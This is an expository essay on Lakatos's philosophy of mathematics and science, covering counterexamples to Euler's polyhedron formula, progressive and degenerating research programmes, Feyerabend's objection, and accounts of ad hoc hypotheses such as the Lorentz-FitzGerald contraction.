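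A pupil objects to the third step, because taking a triangle out of the middle of the network removes a face but no edges or vertices. The teacher replies that one should remove only boundary triangles. The pupil then finds an order of removal for the cube in which removing the eighth triangle, a boundary triangle, leaves two disconnected triangles and changes the total by 1. The teacher could say that by "boundary triangle" he had meant one whose removal keeps the network connected. He declines because, he says, honest people do not change their position with sentences that begin "I meant". He now claims only that some suitable order exists.

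These objections undermine the proof but not the formula, since V − E + F is still 2 for the cube. Lakatos called a case that refutes a step of the proof a local counterexample, and a case that refutes the conjecture a global one. Euler's formula also has many global counterexamples.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested cubes: a large cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
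| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Two tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) that share an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Crested cube: a small cube standing in the middle of a large cube's top face | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Kepler's "urchin", a spiky solid with twelve star-shaped faces | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |
| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Simon Lhuilier published the nested cubes and the picture frame in 1812–13, soon after Cauchy's proof. He got the idea for the nested cubes from a friend's mineral collection, which contained translucent crystals with another crystal inside. Hessel rediscovered the nested cubes in 1832, also from studying crystals, and added the joined tetrahedra.

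### Monster-barring

One could give up the conjecture. A pupil called Delta instead says that nested cubes are a "monster", not a polyhedron. Lakatos called this response monster-barring. Its users redefine "polyhedron", or a word in its definition, to exclude the counterexample.

Delta's chief model was Ernest de Jonquières, who wrote in 1890 that Cauchy's proof had made the formula "absolutely indubitable". He dismissed the nested cubes as two separate polyhedra, since a point cannot travel from one surface to the other. He excluded the picture frame with a cleverer test. Any plane through a point in the frame's opening gives a cross-section in two separate pieces, whereas a genuine polyhedron, he said, always allows some plane through the point that does not. But Lakatos pointed out that this test also excludes some dented solids with no tunnel through them. The feature Jonquières had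 found had little to do with why the formula fails for the picture frame.

Some of these definitions were good. August Möbius required that exactly two faces meet at every edge, which excluded the joined tetrahedra because four faces meet at the edge they share. Modern textbooks still use his definition. Delta's method is faulty because he produces each definition when a counterexample requires it and then claims the word always meant that. Musgrave's economists did the same with their balanced budget.

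Another pupil, Alpha, suggests that Delta save himself trouble by defining a polyhedron as any figure for which V − E + F = 2. The conjecture could then never be refuted, because it would mean only that figures satisfying the formula satisfy it. Some real mathematicians made similar moves. In 1860 Richard Baltzer proposed a special name for solids that break Euler's formula, because he did not consider them genuine polyhedra. Ludwig Schläfli, who accepted other star-shaped solids, had already rejected the urchin because its V − E + F was not 2.

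### Monster-adjustment and exception-barring

The urchin also illustrates a less drastic response, monster-adjustment, which keeps the definition but describes the case differently. Its faces are twelve five-pointed stars that pass through one another, but on a wooden model only the points of the stars are visible, and these are triangles. *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* (Bağçe and Başkent, 2009) gives the new count as 32 vertices, 90 edges and 60 triangular faces, so 32 − 90 + 60 = 2, as Euler's formula requires.

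Both counts are correct for the figure they describe, but the second does not remove the difficulty, because anyone who accepts star-shaped faces still has a figure whose total is −6. The pupils who reject the adjustment also have a geometrical reason. The triangles form groups of five, each lying in one plane around a hidden pentagon, as one would expect if each group were a single star.

Mathematicians who use exception-barring are more candid, because they accept that the counterexamples are polyhedra and restrict the conjecture. They can list the exclusions piecemeal: "For all polyhedra that have no cavities, tunnels or multiple structure, V − E + F = 2." The walker's "except on mountains" restricted a claim in the same way. There is no guarantee that such a list is complete, and this one isn't. The crested cube has no cavity or tunnel, and no edge or vertex at which separate solids meet,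 but its V − E + F is 3.

They can also retreat to a domain that seems safe, such as convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. Lakatos called this strategic withdrawal. The formula is true of all convex polyhedra, but it is also true of many others, such as an L-shaped block, which has a dent and gives 12 − 18 + 8 = 2. Knowing that the convex cases are safe does not explain why the L-shaped block satisfies the formula when the picture frame does not.

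### Lemma-incorporation

Cauchy's proof fails on the picture frame at the first step, which is to remove a face and stretch the remaining rubber surface flat. Without that face, the rubber still forms a tube that closes on itself, so it can't be spread flat without tearing. The nested cubes fail at the same step, because removing a face from one surface leaves the other closed. The L-shaped block presents no difficulty, because a dent doesn't stop the rubber from being stretched flat.

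The crested cube passes the first step but fails the second. The upper face of the large cube is a ring around the base of the small one. A line drawn across the ring, from its outer boundary to its inner boundary, does not divide it into two pieces, so the line adds an edge without adding a face. Only one face has this defect, and the solid's total is too high by 1.

Lakatos called the steps of the proof lemmas. In what he called lemma-incorporation, mathematicians find the lemma that a counterexample violates and make it a condition of the theorem. Bağçe and Başkent state the result as V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron that meets three conditions: it can be stretched flat once a face is removed, each face is in one piece without holes, and the triangles in the flattened network can be removed in a suitable order. The philosopher Gregory Currie puts the change in logical notation. If Px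 means that x is a polyhedron and Qx means that x satisfies the formula, the conjecture was "for all x, if Px then Qx". The new theorem is "for all x, if P′x then Qx", where P′x means that x satisfies the premises of the proof.

This is better than a list of exceptions because Cauchy's argument depends on its conditions. The condition that the surface can be stretched flat excludes every solid with a tunnel, including ones nobody has thought of, but not the L-shaped block. Convexity is just as easy to check, but the argument doesn't need it. The new theorem also avoids the emptiness of Alpha's definition, since you can check whether a surface stretches flat without counting its vertices, edges and faces.

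The cylinder shows that a proof can rely on an unstated assumption. If we take away the top, the rest stretches flat into a disc with a ring around it. The second step seems safe as well, because with no vertices there are no diagonals to draw, so it is trivially true that every diagonal divides a face. Yet vertices minus edges plus faces gives 0 − 2 + 3 = 1, not 2. Mathematicians then have to look for a hidden lemma. Lakatos's summary, as given in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), a discussion of his method, allows that the "guilty lemma" may have been hidden or misidentified. A later version of the theorem therefore requires that edges end in vertices. If we put one vertex on each circle of the cylinder and join the two vertices by an edge down the side, the total becomes 2 − 3 + 3 = 2.

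Bağçe and Başkent doubt that lemma-incorporation is free of ad hoc repairs. They observe that in practice people turn a lemma into a condition only when they have a counterexample to it, and that there is no obvious point at which to stop looking for hidden lemmas. They are right that the condition is added only after a counterexample is found. But the lemma about stretching was already part of Cauchy's argument before Lhuilier published his picture-frame counterexample, so nobody invented it to exclude picture frames.

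Hidden lemmas are harder to rule out in a thought experiment with rubber sheets than in a modern proof with explicit axioms and rules. Lakatos's editors claimed that modern proofs of this kind are not fallible in any serious sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees, as long as nobody reinterprets the logic, but adds that such a proof establishes only that the theorem is true if the axioms are.

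### A formula that covers the exceptions

Lemma-incorporation still has a drawback, because each new condition leaves fewer polyhedra for the theorem to cover. As one of the pupils puts it, "Proof-analysis, when increasing certainty, decreases content." Some of these losses are unnecessary. For example, a cube with a square tunnel drilled straight through it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces (four outer sides, four tunnel walls and two ring-shaped ends). So V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, although this solid violates two of the theorem's conditions.

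To see whether this is a coincidence, one needs to know what the total is when it isn't 2. A pupil called Zeta approaches this by pasting solids together. Two ordinary polyhedra have a combined total of 4. If we paste them together along a matching face, two faces disappear. The edges and vertices around the join also merge, but a polygon has as many edges as vertices, so these losses cancel. The total falls to 2, as it should for one ordinary solid. If we paste two U-shaped blocks together at both ends to make a frame, four faces disappear and the total is 0. In general, a closed surface with g tunnels has

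V − E + F = 2 − 2g

provided that no face has a hole in it. Mathematicians call g the genus of the surface.

The other exceptions need two small additions. Each hole in a face raises the total by 1, as it did in the crested cube, and separate surfaces simply add their totals. With c separate surfaces, g tunnels in all and r holes in faces, the formula becomes

V − E + F = 2c − 2g + r

| Solid | c | g | r | 2c − 2g + r |
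|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cube | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Nested cubes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Picture frame | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Crested cube | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Cube with a square tunnel | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Urchin, with stars as faces | 1 | 4 | 0 | −6 |

The drilled cube gives 2 because its tunnel lowers the total by 2 and its two ring-shaped faces raise it by 2. More surprisingly, twelve pentagons joined in the urchin's pattern form a surface with four tunnels, although no tunnel is visible in the wooden model. The joined tetrahedra do not form a proper surface, but counting them separately gives 4. Merging two pairs of vertices and one pair of edges then lowers the total by 1, to 3.

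Jonquières was right, in a way, that nested cubes are two polyhedra. The formula gives the correct total when they are counted as two surfaces, so there is no longer any reason to exclude them. Lakatos thought that such work also changes how we should regard definitions. In a passage quoted in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, he grants that polyhedra may at first have little in common except their name. But after centuries of proofs and refutations, mathematicians classify them by properties that matter to the theory, such as the number of tunnels, and it becomes more plausible that the classes are real.

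### What can replace a proof?

When a scientist's prediction fails, the auxiliary hypotheses used to derive it correspond to the lemmas in a proof. Turning one of them into a scope condition is much like lemma-incorporation, but riskier. Anyone can see that a rubber picture frame won't lie flat, whereas Duhem's physicist has to find the false assumption through further experiments, which depend on assumptions of their own. The restricted law may also still have exceptions. A theorem follows once mathematicians have made every lemma a condition, but a physicist who restricts the law about boiling water to standard pressure still has to explain De Luc's airless water.

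Explaining the mechanism behind a law can serve some of the purposes of a proof. Water boils when its vapour pressure matches the pressure around it, so the schoolbook law that water boils at 100°C assumes that the surrounding pressure is one atmosphere, which is false on a mountain. The mechanism shows which condition to add to the law and what to expect when that condition fails. It also reveals something like a hidden lemma, since bubbles of vapour must be able to form, and they form less easily in water without dissolved air. De Luc's flask resembles the cylinder in that it met every condition in the restricted law and was still an exception to it.

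But a mechanism is an empirical claim too. Phlogiston theorists also had an account of what happens when metal is heated, and a scope condition derived from it would have been no more reliable than that account. So a mechanism used to excuse a failed prediction needs evidence independent of that failure. The pressure rule has such evidence, because physicists can measure the vapour pressure of water in a closed vessel without boiling the water.

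## How did Lakatos separate progressive from degenerating research programmes?

Independent evidence for a repair can take centuries to arrive. Copernicus's theory of 1543 implied that the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones as the Earth travels round the Sun. Nobody could detect any shift, and Copernicans replied that the stars were too far away for it to show. They were right, but astronomers had no instruments good enough to measure the shift until 1838, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Someone who looked only at this reply in 1700 could reasonably have called it an excuse, although Copernican astronomy as a whole was doing very well by then.

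Lakatos proposed that philosophers judge a whole series of theories, instead of a single theory or repair as they had been doing. He made this proposal in his 1968 paper and discussed it at greater length in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970).

### The hard core and the protective belt

Lakatos called such a series a research programme. Its theories share a hard core, the central claims that the programme's supporters decide not to give up. In Newton's programme, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To predict where Mars will appear in the sky tonight, astronomers also need auxiliary hypotheses about optics and about the positions, masses and speeds of the planets. These hypotheses form the protective belt. When a prediction fails, scientists change the belt so that they can keep the core. Lakatos called the rule of never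 blaming the core the negative heuristic (a "heuristic" is guidance on how to do research).

A programme also has a positive heuristic, or guidance on what to try next. Lakatos illustrated it with Newton's work on the planets. Newton began with one point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like Sun. His own third law of motion ruled this out, because the planet must also pull on the Sun, so he let both revolve round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with balls, let the balls spin, allowed the planets to pull on one another and eventually made them bulge. No observation prompted the early steps, and Newton could foresee most of the later ones. Lakatos thought Newton must have known his first models were false, so a counterexample to one would not have surprised him.

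Lakatos described an imaginary planet that strays from its calculated path. A Newtonian suggests that an unknown planet is pulling it off course, and works out where to look. Nobody finds the unknown planet, so the Newtonian suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it and sends up a satellite to detect the cloud. The satellite detects nothing, so the Newtonian revises the theory behind its instruments. Lakatos said that if this revision finally brings success, nobody will doubt that the episode was a triumph. But a strict referee would have stopped the work after the first or second failure.

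### Two conditions and three kinds of failure

For Lakatos, a programme is progressive if each new theory in the series predicts something that neither its predecessor nor any rival predicted, and if some of these predictions come true. The successes need only come "intermittently". A programme is degenerating if its changes bring no new predictions, or if the new predictions keep failing. One of his favourite examples of a successful prediction was the return of a comet in 1758, which Edmond Halley had predicted with the help of Newton's theory.

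Lakatos also distinguished three senses in which a change to a theory can be ad hoc:

- it predicts nothing new;
- it predicts something new, but none of the new predictions has come true;
- it does not follow from the programme's positive heuristic, even if it makes new predictions and some of them come true.

Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, gives a nearly pure case of a change to a theory that predicts nothing new. Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that a huge piece of Jupiter broke away as a comet and passed close to the Earth, parting the Red Sea and bringing down the walls of Jericho, before it became the planet Venus. Such events should have caused havoc elsewhere too, but several peoples who kept good records at the time mentioned none. Velikovsky replied that these peoples had been too traumatised to remember. The only evidence for this amnesia was the gap in the records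 it was supposed to explain.

Ptolemy's equant is a plausible example of a change that works but does not follow from the positive heuristic. Ancient astronomers tried to build every heavenly motion out of circles travelled at constant speed. Ptolemy let a planet's speed vary along its circle so that it looked constant only from an off-centre point, the equant. This improved predictions but went against the guidance that he and his predecessors had followed, and Copernicus later objected to it for that reason.

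Without this requirement, anyone could make a bad repair look acceptable by attaching an unrelated prediction to it. Velikovsky could have combined his amnesia hypothesis with a forecast of next year's wheat harvest. If the forecast came true, the combination would have had new content and a successful prediction, but neither would have had anything to do with comets.

Lakatos was more tolerant than Popper of restrictions that have no explanation yet. As he read Popper, a good theory never absorbs a counterexample by declaring that "all bodies are Newtonian except for seventeen anomalous ones". Lakatos allowed such lists, because every theory has unexplained exceptions. He counted a new version of a theory as a step forward if it explained at least some of the exceptions the previous version left unexplained. He thought it hardly matters whether scientists call the rest refutations or exceptions,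 as long as they treat them as real problems. On this view, the first person to overload a spring may restrict Hooke's law straight away, but losing interest in overloaded springs afterwards would count against them.

### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s John Couch Adams in England and Le Verrier in France independently assumed that Newton's laws were right and used the errors in Uranus's predicted path to calculate the mass and orbit of an unknown planet. Le Verrier wrote to the Berlin astronomer Johann Galle, who received the letter on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune that night. It was within one degree, about twice the width of the full Moon, of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

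Some of the new content was wrong. Le Verrier's orbit put the planet about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the true figure is about 30. But he had the direction right for the years that mattered, and nobody had any other reason to expect a planet in that part of the sky.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Newton's theory could explain most, but not all, of the slow movement of Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun. Simon Newcomb later put the unexplained remainder at 43 arcseconds (43/3,600 of a degree) per century. Le Verrier proposed that unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit caused it, and when a country doctor reported a dark spot crossing the Sun, he accepted the spot as a planet, Vulcan. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades, especially during eclipses, but never confirmed it.

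The two repairs had the same form, and Worrall points out that both led to further predictions astronomers could test. The predictions came true for Neptune but not for Vulcan.

| Change | Does it predict anything new? | Has any of it come true? | Does it follow from the positive heuristic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vulcan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ptolemy's equant | Yes, more accurate positions | Yes | No |
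| Velikovsky's amnesia | No | Nothing to check | No |

Le Verrier was as reasonable in proposing Vulcan in 1859 as in proposing Neptune in 1846. If anything, he had better grounds the second time, since the method had already worked once. He therefore couldn't have used Lakatos's standard to decide in advance which planet to believe in. Both proposals are permissible under that standard, but only Neptune earns credit, and that could be settled only after astronomers had looked for the planets.

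Astronomers kept Newton's theory after Vulcan failed to explain Mercury's orbit, and Lakatos thought they were right to do so. But some were willing to change the law of gravitation. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, which would account for Mercury. Musgrave used such proposals to argue that scientists do not generally protect a hard core by decision, as Lakatos had claimed. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal*, suggests a better reason for astronomers' reluctance to change the law. An influence that spreads out evenly from a point, as light does, weakens with the square of the distance, because the surface of a sphere grows with the square of its radius. An exponent of 2.00000016 would have fitted Mercury's orbit but made gravity harder to understand.

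### The verdict on Marxism

Lakatos's main example of degeneration was Marxism. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says it predicted that the working class would grow poorer in absolute terms, the first socialist revolution would occur in the most industrialised society, socialist societies would have no revolutions, and socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with one another. Workers' living standards rose, the revolution came in Russia, Hungarians rebelled in 1956, and China quarrelled with the Soviet Union. Marxists explained each failed prediction, for example by attributing the rise in living standards to imperialism. Lakatos said that they had "cooked up" all their auxiliary hypotheses after the event.

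Lakatos thus described a programme whose supporters began with bold predictions that failed, and later stopped making any. His distinction between a theory and a series of theories also resolves an apparent contradiction in the usual criticism. People often say both that the facts have refuted Marxism and that nothing could refute it. On Lakatos's account, these claims may be about different things. Particular Marxist theories made predictions that failed, while the programme survived because its supporters kept replacing those theories.

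The complaint about timing is weaker than it looks, however, because Adams and Le Verrier also proposed Neptune only after Uranus was found to be off its predicted orbit. The Marxist repairs should be judged one at a time, by whether each predicted anything new. If profits from colonies explain why British workers were better off, for instance, then workers in industrial countries with few colonies should have done worse. This prediction can be tested and may well be false, but in that case the repair failed because its new content was wrong, rather than because it had none.

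Lakatos was not a neutral judge of this case. He had been a communist organiser in Hungary, had helped purge its universities and had later spent several years in one of the regime's prison camps. The encyclopedia says that he wanted a standard that would class Soviet Marxism as unscientific. His verdict could still be right, but this motive affects how much the verdict can support his standard.

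### What counts as new?

Lakatos first defined a new prediction as one about something not already known. In November 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the missing 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit, and physicists have generally regarded this as strong evidence for the theory. But astronomers had known about the discrepancy since 1859, so under Lakatos's definition explaining it gave the theory no support.

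Lakatos accepted an amendment from the philosopher Elie Zahar that lets a known fact count as new for a programme if no rival predicts it and the programme's hard core was not devised to explain it. Lakatos and Zahar argued that the anomalous precession of Mercury's orbit qualifies, since Einstein had designed general relativity to solve other problems.

In 1907 Einstein wrote to a friend that he hoped a new theory of gravitation would explain Mercury's perihelion. An earlier version of his theory predicted an advance of only 18 arcseconds per century, and he later listed this among his reasons for dropping that version. He was thinking about Mercury throughout, so it is doubtful whether the perihelion result passes Zahar's test.

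Worrall asks a narrower question, which is whether scientists used the data to construct the theory, usually by setting the value of some adjustable quantity. If they did, the theory was bound to fit those data, so the fit can't support its core. General relativity passes this test. For each orbit, it implies that Mercury's perihelion advances by an angle of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

in radians, where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of Mercury's orbit and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. Astronomers already had values for all of these. Putting them in gives about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds. Einstein could want this answer as much as he liked, but the formula contains nothing that he could have adjusted to get it.

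By the same reasoning, Le Verrier's success in accounting for Uranus is no evidence for Newton's laws, because he used the observations of Uranus to work out Neptune's mass and orbit. Galle's observation of Neptune is evidence for them, because nobody had used it in that calculation.

Worrall also applies the test to the rivalry between Ptolemy and Copernicus. Mars normally drifts eastwards against the stars but occasionally stops and moves backwards. Ptolemaic astronomers accounted for this by adding a smaller circle, an epicycle, and choosing its size and speed to match what they saw. The epicycle then let them correctly predict that Mars would be brightest in the middle of its backward motion, so it was less ad hoc than its reputation suggests. But Copernicus's theory accounts for both facts without any such adjustment, because in it the Earth periodically overtakes Mars, which makes Mars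 seem to go backwards and brings it closest to us at the same time. Worrall concludes that these observations give some support to Ptolemy's theory and more to Copernicus's.

The amendment could itself be called ad hoc, because Zahar introduced it after Lakatos's standard had given the wrong answer about Mercury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that it may look suspicious but judges it an improvement. We can test it as Lakatos would test any other repair, by asking whether it led to anything new. Lakatos and Zahar also used it to explain why astronomers were right to prefer Copernicus. Nearly everyone already thought they were right, so by Lakatos's original definition this result was not new and does not count in the amendment's favour. By the amended definition it was new, because Zahar had been thinking about Mercury and not about Copernicus. The amendment therefore passes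 the test only if we have already accepted it.

Worrall's reason for discounting data that went into a theory avoids the circularity, because it doesn't depend on any verdict about the history of astronomy. A theory with an adjustable quantity may fit a set of observations whatever they turn out to be, in which case a good fit doesn't test the theory. By this reasoning, the verdict on Marxism does little to support Lakatos's methodology, because he wanted that verdict from the start.

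### Feyerabend's objection: why not wait a bit longer?

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought that Lakatos's methodology had no force. If a programme needs only intermittent success, its supporters can always say that the next success is on its way. "Why not wait a bit longer?", he asked in *Against Method* (1975). He argued that if scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered, but if they may continue, the standard permits everything. He compared the permissive version to a state whose police may call people criminals but may never arrest anyone.

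Lakatos gives a good example of a recovery. In 1815 William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, taking hydrogen as 1. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an obvious counterexample. Prout's followers said the samples were impure and set about purifying them. According to Lakatos, their work greatly improved purification methods, but chlorine stayed at about 35.5. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas declared Prout's idea to be without foundation.

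In the twentieth century, Ernest Rutherford's school realised that two forms of an element can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still differ in weight. Ordinary chlorine is roughly three parts of a form with weight 35 to one part of a form with weight 37, which averages 35.5. In a sense the samples really had been impure, but only after physicists had changed what "pure" meant. Delta did much the same with "polyhedron". The difference is that physicists could separate the two forms by physical methods and weigh them. (Prout was still not exactly right. With hydrogen as 1, the lighter form of chlorine weighs about 34.7, because atoms lose a little mass when their parts bind together.)

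Lakatos said there was never any reason to eliminate Prout's programme, but he had the benefit of hindsight. A chemist in 1890 could not have known that the explanation would come from a quite different line of research, and many understandably gave up. Any deadline short enough to stop the search for Vulcan in good time would probably have ended the search for whole-number atomic weights too.

Lakatos replied to Feyerabend by separating appraisal from advice. He held that philosophers can say how a programme is doing, but that it isn't their job to tell scientists what to work on. Scientists may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they publicly admit which predictions failed and that new ones are lacking. He did not always keep to this division. In *The History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971), he said that journals should refuse to publish scientists who stay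 with a degenerating programme, and that foundations should refuse to fund them. Such a policy would enforce his appraisals, but it would also deny support to a scientist in Prout's position.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the dilemma unresolved and finds no developed answer to it in Lakatos's letters to Feyerabend, only cheerful threats to demolish him. Feyerabend seems right that the methodology sets no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme. But scientists would still have a duty to keep an honest record of how a programme is doing, which is less than Lakatos originally promised but stricter than "anything goes". An astronomer in 1890 could keep looking for Vulcan, but could not honestly say that the search was going well. Similarly, someone who narrows a theory's domain after a failure would have to record that the theory used to cover the excluded cases.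 Other people can then use the record to decide what to study or fund, and they need not all decide alike.

Judging whether a programme is progressing also requires agreement on what the programme is. Allan takes up Feyerabend's complaint that historians can identify a hard core only with hindsight, as Lakatos admitted, and that they have no clear rules for doing so. Allan offers no solution. This matters in a live dispute because supporters who lose a central claim can say it was always part of the protective belt. They could avoid the suspicion that they had reclassified it by writing down beforehand which claims they regard as central.

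### A verdict that lasted thirteen years

Other researchers soon applied Lakatos's terms to their own fields, including psychology. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement and help, compared two programmes that tried to explain why groups differ in their average scores on intelligence tests. The environmentalist programme attributed the differences to upbringing and circumstances, while the hereditarian programme attributed them to genes. Urbach judged that the environmentalist programme was degenerating compared with its rival.

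In 1987 the political scientist James Flynn published evidence from fourteen countries that test scores had risen greatly from one generation to the next. The higher-scoring groups were the children and grandchildren of the lower-scoring ones, so genetic differences could not account for the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Lakatos, which Musgrave co-wrote, concludes that the supposedly degenerating programme had moved into the lead. It calls Urbach's paper something of an "own goal" for the methodology, but notes that the methodology allows for such reversals.

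Flynn's result is embarrassing, but it does not fit neatly into Lakatos's categories. Environmentalists had not predicted gains of that size, so they could not claim the kind of predictive success that Newton's theory had with Halley's comet. A rise over time also does not establish what causes a difference between two groups living at the same time. But Flynn did show that something other than genes can produce very large differences between groups, which hereditarians had found hard to believe. This made Urbach's ranking look premature. It also supports Lakatos's later caution about giving advice, because a foundation that had acted on the ranking in 1974 would have stopped funding the wrong people.

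### Programmes that nobody can test yet

Lakatos's two categories fit badly when the experiments that could decide a programme's fate are out of reach. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposes a third category for these cases. A programme is stagnant if it meets four conditions:

- it has gone without empirical success for so long that its own researchers see this as a problem;
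- no rival is doing better;
- the obstacle is a limit on what people can test or work out, not a mistake in the programme;
- the questions are important enough that people still want to work on them.

Branahl's main examples come from fundamental physics. Some theories that go beyond the standard model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, postulate particles that could appear only at energies of around 10¹⁵ GeV (a unit of energy). Present accelerators reach about 10⁴ GeV, and a planned successor might reach 10⁵ in some forty years. Testing a quantum theory of gravity directly would take even higher energies. But some versions of supersymmetry, a popular proposed extension of the standard model, predicted particles within reach of existing machines, and Branahl counts the versions that experiments have excluded as degenerating.

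Lakatos does not set how long a programme must go without success before it counts as degenerating. He remarks that whatever number one chose, Feyerabend would win, and he expects each discipline to have its own rough idea. He thinks that calling a programme degenerating might be a reason to delay building a very expensive accelerator until there are signs of progress.

Supporters of any programme in trouble could easily place it in the new category, since they can nearly always say that the decisive test is beyond present means. Branahl answers that pseudoscience can never qualify, because its problems always lie in the programme itself. That seems too confident, because the two sides are usually arguing about whether the fault lies in the programme. His condition about importance doesn't help much either, because he measures importance partly by funding and the number of active researchers,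 and a degenerating programme can have plenty of both.

The condition about limits is more useful if people can check the limit without relying on the programme's excuses. Physicists can calculate the energy a proposed particle requires and compare it with what an accelerator delivers, and critics of the theory will get the same figures. Velikovsky's supporters could also say that the decisive records were out of reach, but they would have no independent way to show that anyone had forgotten anything.

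## What exactly is wrong with an ad hoc repair?

Physicists sometimes call a repair ad hoc even though they could test it. The best-known case involves the nineteenth-century theory that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, much as sound travels through air. If so, the Earth must be moving through the ether, and in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect this motion. They split a beam of light in two, sent the halves along arms at right angles, and used mirrors to bring them back together.

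### A testable hypothesis that physicists called ad hoc

Suppose the apparatus moves through the ether at speed v in the direction of one arm. If the arm has length L, and c is the speed of light, the trip out and back takes

L/(c − v) + L/(c + v) = (2L/c) ÷ (1 − v²/c²)

Along the other arm, which also has length L, the trip takes slightly less time:

(2L/c) ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

Turning the apparatus should therefore have changed which beam came back later, but Michelson and Morley found no effect close to the expected size. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently proposed that objects moving through the ether contract in the direction of their motion, by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²). With that contraction, both trips take the same time. At its orbital speed of 30 km/s, the Earth would be about 6 cm thinner in its direction of travel.

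Michelson found the hypothesis "rather artificial". Einstein called it ad hoc and highly unsatisfactory in 1915, and Lorentz wrote to him that year that he had thought the same. Popper used the hypothesis in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* as his example of a repair that nobody can test independently of the result it explains.

In 1959 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that it was a bad example. The contraction makes the two times equal only if the arms are equally long. If their lengths are L₁ and L₂, the times differ by

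2(L₁ − L₂) ÷ (c√(1 − v²/c²))

This difference depends on v. The Earth's speed through the ether should vary over the day and the year, so the two beams should drift slowly out of step. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for the drift with arms of unequal length and found none. They published the result in 1932, though Smid dates the experiment to 1931. The contraction hypothesis was therefore testable and, taken alone, false. (If clocks moving through the ether also run slow by the same factor, the theory no longer implies a drift.)

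Schindler reports in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* that Popper conceded the point but still thought the contraction hypothesis less testable than Einstein's theory. Testability probably wasn't what bothered the physicists. According to the historian Gerald Holton, nobody proposed such tests to decide whether to accept the contraction.

### Independent evidence

Many philosophers have since said that a repair is ad hoc if the only evidence for it is the anomaly it removes. Velikovsky's appeal to collective amnesia is a clear case, because its only support was the gap in the records. The contraction hypothesis also qualifies, because the only evidence for it was the failure to detect the ether.

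Neptune is a problem for this account. In the summer of 1846 the only evidence for the planet was that Uranus deviated from its predicted orbit, so on this account the hypothesis was ad hoc until Galle found Neptune that September. Worrall accepts this. But the philosopher Jarrett Leplin found no evidence that astronomers at the time regarded the hypothesis as ad hoc, or as unsound in any other way.

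Grünbaum concluded in 1976 that a repair with testable consequences beyond the original anomaly is still ad hoc if those consequences haven't yet been confirmed, or if tests have already refuted them. By this definition, the Lorentz-FitzGerald contraction was ad hoc in 1895 because it lacked such evidence, and ad hoc after 1932 because the evidence was against it. The definition explains how a repair can stop being ad hoc. But it also makes every repair ad hoc when first proposed, so it can't separate the Neptune hypothesis from Velikovsky's appeal to collective amnesia when people have to decide which to investigate.

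Other critics deny that independent evidence is enough to make a repair acceptable. Boudry describes a parapsychologist who says that psychic powers fade when sceptics are watching. The parapsychologist can point to many sessions that fit this claim, yet the claim still looks like an evasion. In a similar example, a creationist says that God put the fossils in the rocks, and every newly discovered fossil fits that claim.

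These examples are weaker than they look, because evidence that both sides expect doesn't favour either one. We would also expect sessions to fail in front of a sceptic if nobody had psychic powers and sceptics were good at spotting tricks. Likewise, anyone who thinks fossils are the remains of animals expects more of them to turn up. The parapsychologist could get better evidence by hiding a sceptic behind a one-way mirror in half of the sessions, keeping the controls the same in all of them, and checking whether the powers fail only in that half.

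The Higgs mechanism, which physicists use to explain why elementary particles have mass, is a harder case. Physicists called it ad hoc because they had to put the particle masses in by hand from experiments, and because one quantity needed an unexplained adjustment over 34 orders of magnitude. In 2012 experimenters at CERN found the particle that the mechanism implies. Simon Friederich and two colleagues concluded that the mechanism was no longer ad hoc, though they admitted that the discovery had solved none of these problems. Schindler replies that the complaint still stands if the reasons for it remain. He seems right about how physicists use the word, but they are now complaining about unexplained numbers in a theory they accept, not accusing anyone of trying to save a theory from refutation.

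### Reasons from theory

In 1975 Leplin published a list of about a dozen conditions that a repair must meet to be ad hoc. There must be no other evidence for the repair, no use for it outside the original experiment and no theoretical reason to believe it. The theory must also have other problems, connected so that a satisfactory solution to one would help with the rest.

This describes the ether theory quite well. After Henri Poincaré criticised him in 1900, Lorentz admitted that inventing a special hypothesis for each new experimental result was somewhat artificial. But Leplin's last condition implies that a repair to a theory with only one problem can't be ad hoc, and both Schindler and Smid reject that consequence. "All bread nourishes, except the bread that didn't" is a bad repair even if the theory of bread has no other problems.

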